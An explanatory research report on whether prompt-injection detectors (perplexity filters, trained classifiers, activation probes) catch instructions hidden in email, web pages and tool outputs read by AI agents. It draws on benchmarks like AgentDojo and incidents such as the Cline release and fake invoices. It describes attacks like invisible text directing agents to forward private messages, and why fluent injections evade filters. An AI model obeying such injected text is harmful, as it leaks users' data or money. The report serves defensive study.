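# Can language models detect instructions hidden in the data they process?

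## What is a hidden instruction, and what does it mean to detect one?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts text into the model's input to make the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. The danger grew when developers gave models tools. A model that reads mail, browses the web, edits files or runs code on someone's behalf is called an agent. It reads a lot of text written by strangers, and it can act on what it reads.

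*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences against prompt injection into those that try to detect the attacker's text, those that train or prompt the model to tell instructions from data, and those that isolate an agent's tool calls from the part of the system that plans. Detection is appealing because a developer can add a detector to an existing agent without changing the rest. But the published results are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as an injection and as detecting one.

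### From the inbox to the model's input

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's five unread messages. Four are routine. The fifth is from a sender the user has never met and looks like a newsletter, but it has a paragraph near the end instructing AI assistants to forward the user's ten latest private messages to an outside address.

The model behind the assistant can reach the inbox only through a tool call, a short structured request that it writes to the mail program. The software around the model carries out the call, collects the text of the five messages (the tool output) and appends it to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation as input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own tool call and the five messages, including the stranger's paragraph. It may respond with a summary for the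 user, or with a second tool call that forwards ten private messages. The software may carry out that call too, with the user's own permissions, and nothing in the call itself shows whether it came from the user's request or the stranger's.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Marker tokens divide the sequence by role: system, user, tool. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more authority than tool outputs. This training has some effect, but the markers are themselves tokens and, like the rest of the sequence, only affect which continuations are likely. No rule inside the model prevents it from acting on a sentence in a tool output. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of any formal way for a model to tell instructions from data. Researchers have begun to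 measure how models represent the different roles internally.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate channels for instructions and data.

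Signs of where a text comes from can still reduce compliance with injected instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from real web pages and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise such pages. When the models received a page as plain text, compliance with the injected instruction reached 8% for the smaller ones. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The cues were web markup, so the numbers do not carry over directly to role labels, but they are consistent with the view that role labels make compliance less likely without preventing it.

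### Direct and indirect, visible and invisible

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to break its operator's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page, file or calendar entry that the agent reads, and the user is usually the victim. The newsletter is an example of indirect injection. Sublime Security uses the terms differently, reserving "direct" for text meant to make an email agent act and "indirect" for text meant to make a security scanner pass a malicious message. Under the more common definition, both are indirect because both arrive by email.

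Attackers used indirect injections against working products in 2026. In February, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, a coding agent, reportedly after exploiting a prompt injection weakness in the agent that sorted the project's incoming bug reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the release remained the current version for about eight hours and installed an extra program but no malicious code. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second case, from October, in which fake invoices for about $88,000 contained invisible text telling email agents to forward the message and its attachment to an address at the target company.

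An instruction can be hidden in two ways, which call for different detectors. Some injections are invisible to people. The text may be the same colour as its background, as Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes of some malicious emails, or it may sit in a part of a web page that browsers do not display. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their web injections in such parts. Other injections appear in ordinary type in the middle of an ordinary document, and the user misses them because they have asked an assistant to read it for them.

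Software can search for invisible text without understanding it, and the search is worth running, but finding invisible text does not prove that there is an injection. Microsoft (2026) searched email for a range of characters that mail programs do not show, hoping to find injections. The first version picked up the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because their encoding uses the same characters. After some tuning, the search found finance-themed phishing, whose senders used the characters to get past spam filters rather than to instruct an AI. This kind of search also misses injections written in visible text, such as one printed openly in a newsletter.

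### What counts as an injection

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count a passage in a tool output as an injection if it asks the agent for anything that its user did not request. A colleague's note telling people to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop may look grammatically like an attacker's instruction, but it is not an injection, because it is meant for a human reader and asks nothing of the agent. Inboxes and shared documents are full of such sentences, and a detector that has only learned to recognise commands will flag them all.

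Under this definition, whether a text is an injection depends on what the user asked for. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file, so the agent is following the user's instructions when it acts on the payment details in that file. If the user had asked only for a list of the month's documents, a line in the same file asking the agent to make the payment would be an injection. Even a capable detector therefore lacks some of the information it needs to identify an injection if it receives the file without the conversation.

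Some agents have no user in the conversation. Cline's bug-sorting agent, for example, started whenever a stranger filed a report. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. For such agents, the operator's standing task takes the place of the user's request.

Other researchers use different definitions. Khodayari and colleagues ask whether a text functions as an instruction to a model or agent, rather than quoting or explaining one. Their count includes about 4,000 instructions that serve to protect a site's data, many of which a site owner would call notices rather than attacks. Google pays more attention to purpose. In a scan of public web pages, it found site owners asking AI summarisers to add relevant context, and it classes these requests as benign. By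 Kale and Vishwanath's test they are still injections, since no user asked for the extra context. Whether a detector is right to flag such a page therefore depends on the definition used, so comparing detectors across papers requires care.

An injection can also ask for something less dramatic than a payment. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) includes, among real examples from the security company Barracuda, a résumé with hidden text telling a screening tool to give the candidate top marks. The agent in that case calls no forbidden tool and returns a rating, as its operator wanted, but the rating is wrong.

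### Present, recognised, obeyed

When the assistant opens the newsletter, its input contains an injection. Whether the model recognises the paragraph as an attempt to take control and whether it obeys are separate questions. Papers on detection do not always measure the same one of these three events.

In Sublime Security's tests with the October invoices, the injection was always present, but the models responded differently. Trent reports that some never mentioned the invisible text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report the message. A model that repeats the text has evidently processed it, but it has not raised an alarm and may not have followed the instruction. A model can also stay on its task without detecting the injection, in which case the user is safe but nobody learns of the attack.

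Models obey hidden instructions much less often than they encounter them. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, six open models running as agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs under one style of attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler tested 26 models against a web page that told coding agents to buy a bogus licence key, and four of them paid. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. It depends on the model's ability as well as its tendency to follow the injection. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they try to. Underhill stresses that the rate also depends on permissions, because an agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone.

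Detectors are usually built to detect whether an injection is present. Kale and Vishwanath label a moment in a conversation as positive if the agent has just read injected text, regardless of what it does next. This condition is called exposure. Detecting exposure is sensible because a warning is most useful before the agent acts, but the resulting detection rate can mislead. If an agent obeys 20 of 100 injections and a detector flags only the other 80, its detection rate is 80%, but it has stopped none of the attacks that worked. Kale and Vishwanath therefore report separately how many of the attacks that fooled the agent each detector catches.

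Recognition is harder to observe than either of the other two, because a model may represent something about a text that never shows in its answer. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. A detector can look for a pattern associated with injections in the activations, instead of in the text or the model's reply.

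### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector scores documents from 0 to 1, and its test set has 100 documents with injections and 1,000 clean ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the documents with injections, a detection rate of 90%, and 50 of the clean ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the false-positive rate to 1% (10 documents) but also lowers the detection rate to 70%.

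Each pair of numbers describes the detector at only one threshold, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. The test set has 100,000 possible pairings of an attack with a clean document. If the attack scores higher in 97,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

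A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose that, of 1,000 clean documents, 30 score above every attack and 970 score below every attack. Each attack scores higher than 97% of the clean documents, so the AUROC is 0.97. But a threshold that allows only ten false alarms is higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches no attacks. Another detector might score 97 of 100 attacks above every clean document and the other three below them all. Its AUROC is also 0.97, but it can catch 97% of attacks with no false alarms.

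The share of attacks in the test set matters too. Here it is one document in eleven, but in most real traffic it is far smaller. Kale and Vishwanath work out costs for a million tool outputs, of which 1% are attacks. At that rate, the example detector with its threshold at 0.5 would catch 9,000 of 10,000 attacks and raise 49,500 false alarms, more than five for each attack caught. At 0.8 it would catch 7,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms. The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag stops the agent, false alarms make thousands of users lose their work. If each flag sends the item to a second language model for a slower check, which Kale and Vishwanath say takes on the order of a second, the 58,500 flags at the lower threshold would take about 16 hours to check.

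The operator of a deployed detector also has to choose its threshold without test labels. Kale and Vishwanath compare a default of 0.5 with thresholds that flag 1% of normal tool outputs, either from the applications the detector was trained on or from the new application where it will run. Setting the threshold on the new application requires a sample of its ordinary traffic but no examples of attacks on it. When researchers use the test labels to choose a threshold, such as the one that gives exactly 5% false alarms, the results are useful for comparing detectors but overstate the performance an operator can count on.

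Finally, a false-positive rate depends on which harmless items are in the test. Weather reports, for example, are easy to tell from attacks. The hardest fair comparison is with a matched negative, a harmless case identical to the attack except that it lacks the injection. In the worked example, the matched negative has the same user, request and five messages, with the stranger's paragraph cut out.

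### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the results on detection in agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four applications and fills them with invented data, such as emails, files and transactions. An agent works in them through 74 tools. Each application has its own user tasks and attacker tasks, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same application.

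| Application | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Obtain a security code by email |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

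These numbers are from the 2024 version. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs.

In a test run, the agent receives a user task, such as a question about the day's appointments. The simulated data has slots for injections, such as the body of an email or the description of an event, and the benchmark fills the ones the agent will come across during its task. Some user tasks take up to 18 tool calls. After the run, ordinary program code checks the application's state to see whether the appointments are correct and whether the attacker's email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

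The benchmark therefore scores each run twice, once on the user's task and once on the attacker's. Agents from 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. The benchmark also runs every user task without an attack, which provides clean conversations to compare with the attacked ones. Kale and Vishwanath used it to collect about 23,000 runs per model, covering clean runs and six styles of attack.

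AgentDojo was still in use in 2026, alongside newer benchmarks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which has longer tasks involving shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. AgentDyn also puts more weight on helpful third-party instructions that an agent must follow to complete its user's request. A detector that treats every instruction in a tool output as an attack would interfere with such tasks.

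## Do injected instructions stand out as improbable text?

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and flags the text if the score is too high. It does not look for instructions, so it does not have to tell helpful ones from harmful ones. The method works only if attacks look stranger than ordinary writing. This was true of the attacks for which researchers proposed the filter in 2023, but it is mostly false of injections in plain English, such as the paragraph in the newsletter.

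### Computing perplexity

A language model goes through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Let p₁ be the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to pₙ. Then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

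This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model reads "The meeting starts at noon", with each word as one token, and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| meeting | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| starts | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| noon | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The negative logs add up to 9.90 and average 1.98, which gives a perplexity of about 7.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. If the last word were "covariance", with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be about 72, ten times higher, because one odd word has a large effect on the average in a text this short.

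### From score to filter

To build a filter, a developer first chooses a reference model to do the scoring. Many researchers use GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The reference model can be different from the model the filter protects, and sometimes it has to be. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested defences for GPT-4 but used the open model Llama-2-13b-chat for scoring, because GPT-4 did not provide the necessary probabilities.

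The developer then runs the reference model on clean text and picks a threshold. Liu and colleagues used 100 clean samples from each application and set the threshold so that the filter flagged no more than 1% of them. The developer has to repeat this step for each reference model, because two models can give the same text very different scores.

A single perplexity score for a long document can miss a short injection. Suppose an email has 200 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with an average of 8. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of almost 3,000, but it raises the perplexity of the whole email only from 20 to 32. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*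 (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used windows of ten tokens.

Scoring text in windows raises the risk of false alarms, because each window is another chance for one. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates this effect for a trained detector that also scores text in windows. If each of N windows has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability for the whole document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and 402 windows, the number in a 2,000-word document, the probability is 98%. To keep the document's rate at 1%, each window could raise a false alarm only about once in 40,000 times. The formula assumes that windows are independent, but neighbouring windows are not, so the real rate may be lower. Even so, a developer should set the threshold using the highest window score from each of a set of clean documents as long as those the system will process.

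### The gibberish suffixes of 2023

The filter began as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The strings it finds look like random words and punctuation.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated 1,407 prompts with this method and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt the paper counted as a real attack scored above 200. Jain and colleagues tested 20-token suffixes on five models. The whole-text filter let through at most 1% of the attacks on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

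Even in these early tests, the filters often flagged harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of harmful requests without suffixes. On ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter flagged 6% on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9% on average and 16% for one model. Alon and Kamfonas compared their attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found that some of the ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times those of the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is long because it contains a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written.

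These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern jailbreaks typed by a user, not injections in data, and because automated attacks no longer always produce gibberish. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how BEAST, a different automated attack, changed the perplexity of 21 texts. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine and the maximum perplexity of only two.

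### Why plainly worded injections pass

Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request can be as predictable as a harmless one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, scores 237. "This film is goodd" scores 1,045, although the typo does not change the meaning. A threshold of 1,000, close to the best single value that Alon and Kamfonas found, would flag only the sentence with the typo. A correctly spelled request to forward some messages is ordinary in an email, so a language model will give it a low perplexity.

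Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters for injections. They built seven applications, each for one language task, and inserted instructions for another task into the text the application was processing. The attack combined several known techniques, all in ordinary language. The table gives the share of injections each filter caught, averaged over the injected tasks, and the share of clean texts it flagged.

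| Application's task | Text it processes | Caught, whole text | Caught, windowed | False positives, whole / windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate sentences | News sentences | 23% | 60% | 2% / 4% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | News and encyclopedia text | 17% | 43% | 1% / 1% |
| Summarisation | News | 3% | 25% | 2% / 2% |
| Rating sentiment | Film reviews | 0% | 6% | 3% / 3% |
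| Correcting grammar | Learners' English | 0% | 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Detecting hate speech | Tweets | 0% | 1% | 1% / 2% |
| Detecting spam | Text messages | 0% | 1% | 2% / 2% |

Averaged over the seven applications, the whole-text filter caught about 6% of injections and the windowed filter about 20%. Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to the text still being of good quality after the injection, which keeps its perplexity low. The differences between applications probably also come from how the threshold is set. With 100 clean samples and a limit of 1%, the one or two oddest samples determine the threshold. Edited news contains few oddities, so the threshold is low and some injections exceed it. Tweets and text messages are full of slang and misspellings, which push the threshold much higher, and a well-written injection looks more normal than the text around it.

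*Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, a study by Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul for the security company Trend Micro, found a similar overlap. They plotted GPT-2's perplexities for the benign prompts and attacks in a public dataset, and the two distributions were nearly inseparable. They used only one dataset, and they note that a model other than GPT-2 might give different distributions. But changing the model probably wouldn't help much, since Liu and colleagues used a much larger one and still missed most injections.

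The clearest comparison of gibberish and readable injections comes from Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Injections in emails tried to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. One automated method, Beam Search, produced strings containing unrelated tokens, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, produced readable requests. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, a filter that flags improbable text caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model.

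Google also tested the filter on the newer Gemini 2.0, again with attacks that were not designed to evade it. With the filter on, the attack success rate was 65% for Actor Critic, 98% for Beam Search and more than 99% for TAP. The two tests measured different things, so this Beam Search result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. For Gemini 1.5, Google counted how many attack strings the filter caught. The attack success rate is the rate for the best string that a method found, so a single string below the filter's threshold can produce a very high figure.

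More recent tests have mostly confirmed the weakness, though results vary by type of text. *PVDetector* (2026) compares a perplexity filter with other methods on a cooking assistant that must refuse other topics. The attacks came from the user, so they were direct injections. When the forbidden request was a general instruction, the filter caught between 22% and 76% of plainly worded attacks, depending on the attack style and the model. It caught at most 6% when the request was an exam question. Exam questions tend to be longer, so dilution may explain part of the gap.

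*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) covers injections in a different place, the descriptions in a library of tools from which an agent chooses. On one benchmark, the whole-text filter missed every poisoned description. The windowed filter caught 14% of those written sentence by sentence and 43% of those optimised token by token, which the researchers had designed to stay readable. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources and tested them with six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records.

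### What sets off false alarms

Much of what an agent reads is harmless but hard to predict. A model cannot guess the next digit of an account number from the rest of an invoice, so each digit adds to the score. The same goes for figures in a table, variable names in a program and random characters in a web address. Google's report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false alarms, and that a single threshold or window size may not suit every topic. Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for code, mathematics, misspelled English and text in other languages.

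Detectors based on token probabilities have trouble with foreign-language text, partly because of how models divide it into tokens. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of how to recognise machine-written text, tested such detectors in 18 languages. Two established ones did badly on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic scripts, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. The study attributes this to the tokeniser, which breaks such text into more, smaller pieces and so makes the probability estimates less stable. An injection filter with the same kind of tokeniser would have the same problem, so a threshold set on English emails could flag a harmless Polish one.

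In one recent test, a GPT-2 filter was more likely to flag harmless documents than manipulated ones. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) concerns web pages rewritten so that AI search engines will favour them, a broader category than prompt injection. The filter gave each document a single overall score, with its threshold set on 120 harmless documents. It flagged 15 of 616 manipulated pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 harmless ones (4.5%), so 94% of the pages it flagged were harmless. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the filter already caught very few manipulated pages.

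### Where the filter still helps

Perplexity filters still catch machine-optimised gibberish well, at least when the attacker has not taken the filter into account. In Google's tests of different window sizes, 20-token windows worked best on emails, catching 81% of such attacks with no false positives and about 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In the *PVDetector* comparison, a perplexity filter caught 97% to 100% of GCG attacks built on general instructions, but only 49% to 73% of those built on exam questions.

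The filter can also require very little computation. A model computes token probabilities as it processes its input, so an operator who runs the model can get a perplexity score with almost no extra work, as Google's report notes. This advantage is lost if the operator has to run a separate reference model. *PVDetector* reports 0.11 seconds per item for the perplexity filter, about twice the time of two small trained classifiers.

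Harmless text scores high so often that blocking everything above the threshold would be a poor use of the filter. Jain and colleagues suggest applying other defences to high-perplexity prompts instead of discarding them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes marking the individual tokens that look out of place, using neighbouring tokens as context, which could make this follow-up easier. A second check could focus on the suspicious part of an email, and the agent could carry on if it was only a tracking number.

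## How well do classifiers trained on examples of attacks work?

Unlike a perplexity filter, a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn any feature that distinguishes attacks from harmless text, including the wording of a command. In their developers' tests, two well-known classifiers caught about 95% of attacks or more while flagging 1% of harmless texts. Classifiers have often caught less than 40% of injections from other sources.

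### Building a classifier

The developer collects texts, some with attacks and some without, and labels each one. The developer then usually trains an encoder to classify them. An encoder is a language model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Many injection classifiers use DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. It has already learned a lot about language from general text, so thousands of labelled examples are enough to adapt it.

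A small final layer converts the encoder's numbers into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is an attack. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce its errors. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The error is 0.11 for an attack that scores 0.9 and 1.61 for one that scores 0.2.

Training strengthens a classifier's reliance on any feature that lowers its average error, even if that feature has little to do with attacks, because nothing in this procedure defines an injection. For example, if all the attacks in the training set are emails and all the harmless texts are encyclopedia articles, a classifier can reach a very low error by recognising emails.

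Encoders also limit the length of the input. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. An operator has to split a longer document into segments, score each one and act on the highest score. As with windowed perplexity filters, each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Prompt Guard 2

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of open-source classifiers from Meta, one with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) and the other with 22 million. Each labels text as benign or malicious and needs no special prompt or configuration, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*.

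Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, says the classifier was trained on open datasets of ordinary web text, user prompts, injections and jailbreaks. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks from its tests of earlier versions. It also added a penalty to the measure of error for extreme confidence on harmless examples, so that the classifier would not fit them too closely.

On a private test of direct jailbreaks in English, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The first version of Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, although its AUROC was 0.987, close to the larger model's 0.998. On one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, the larger model takes 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19. Meta also tested both models on AgentDojo, with a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The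 larger model prevented 81% of attacks and the smaller one 78%, compared with 22% for a classifier from the security company ProtectAI.

These results apply to a narrow target, because Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". A newsletter paragraph that politely asks AI assistants to forward ten messages, without telling them to disregard anything, is therefore outside the classifier's stated scope.

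### PromptShield

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) were mainly concerned with false alarms. Because most traffic is harmless, they measured detection at false-positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%. Their training set has 20,000 items, about half of them attacks. They made many of the attacks by using four standard templates to insert a second task into the data of an ordinary request. They took others from HackAPrompt, a public contest in attacking language models. The harmless items include chatbot conversations and requests from applications.

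The test set has about 24,000 items from other datasets. It also uses different phrases to introduce the injected task, so a classifier cannot succeed by memorising the phrases in the training set, but the templates are largely the same. The table gives detection rates for three versions of PromptShield, each built on a different base model, and three earlier classifiers.

| Detector | Parameters | 1% false positives | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
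|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 223 million | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 184 million | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 279 million | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 184 million | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

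If 10,000 of a million tool outputs were attacks, the largest PromptShield model would catch 9,480 of them at a 1% false-positive rate and raise 9,900 false alarms. At a 0.1% rate, it would catch 6,530 and raise 990 false alarms. Most alarms would then be genuine, but the model would miss about a third of the attacks.

The best model is a fine-tuned language model far larger than the usual encoder, but larger models don't always catch more attacks. At the 1% setting, a FLAN-T5 model with 751 million parameters caught 55.6% of attacks, less than the one with 223 million. Training data also affect detection. InjecGuard and the DeBERTa version of PromptShield share a base model, but PromptShield caught twice as many attacks at that setting.

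These rates are somewhat optimistic for an operator, because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data. They also left out tool calls and multi-turn conversations, so the test does not cover agents directly. Headline scores may not hold on other tests. Meta had reported 71% detection at 1% false positives for the first Prompt Guard, but the figure on this test was 12.8%.

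### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often pool several datasets, shuffle them and set part of the pool aside for testing. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so the classifier can score better by relying on quirks that texts in the same dataset share. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores. The study pooled 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, indirect injections, and ordinary prompts and emails.

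In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's activations and compare it with a cut-off. Text encoders might lose more or less accuracy than these probes, but developers train them on the same kinds of pooled data.

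The probe's AUROC on activations from Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996 in the ordinary evaluation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the six datasets with an official test set.

| Dataset | Content | Trained on part of the same dataset | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
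| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron result may be the most worrying for an email assistant. All the emails are harmless, and the probe falsely flagged fewer than 1% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17% when it did not. Performance on an unfamiliar dataset also varied with the language model the probe was built on. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% and a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

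Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. Anything that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of its emails, also reveals the label. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin looked for such shortcuts inside the attack classifier using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by more than half when any one dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most influential features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. For the larger model Gemma 3 27B, the share was 44%.

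The 28% figure ranges from 14% to 56% under stricter and looser definitions. Deleting the 14 features barely changed the AUROC, probably because other features carry similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the loss of accuracy, but the shortcuts do show that the classifier relied partly on the make-up of its training set.

### Existing products on indirect injections

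Fomin also tested detectors that developers already use, this time on injections in emails, code and tables. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Llama Guard, another Meta model, caught 27.4%, with 3.0% false positives. Meta designed Llama Guard to recognise harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those, so its low score on injections is not surprising. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge whether each text was safe, caught 7.1%, with 4.4% false positives. That last result is weak evidence about model judges in general, because in a further test, changing the wording of the prompt moved the detection rate between 11% and 93% and greatly changed the false-positive rate.

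Two classifiers made specifically to detect prompt injection did no better. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82% of harmless texts. Neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Llama Guard accepts descriptions of an agent's tools as input, so Fomin could not test them on InjecAgent.

The probe caught 66.7% of the indirect injections at its default threshold, with 6.8% false positives. At equal false-positive rates, it caught more than Llama Guard and the model judge. But at the strictest setting, Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.5%, fewer than Prompt Guard 2. The results therefore only partly support Fomin's claim in the summary that probes beat all three products at equal false-positive rates.

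A high score can also be misleading. Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of the password-extraction attempts, but all of them open with the same system prompt about guarding a password, so a classifier could get a perfect score by reacting to that prompt alone.

### Web attacks that give no instruction

Some attacks on web agents contain no explicit instructions. For *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 991 malicious passages from five published attacks and 2,707 harmless passages of the same kinds, such as forum comments, emails and image captions. They found explicit instructions in 601 of the malicious passages. The other 390 influence the agent in some other way. In one attack, the attacker alters a product photo so that the software that captions images for the agent writes a caption that serves the attacker.

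Five text detectors caught almost none of these 390 passages. None caught any of the 186 from the text of web pages. Prompt Guard 2 caught 8% of the 204 image captions, and the other four caught none. A passage that contains no request does not meet Kale and Vishwanath's definition of an injection, but it can still harm the user.

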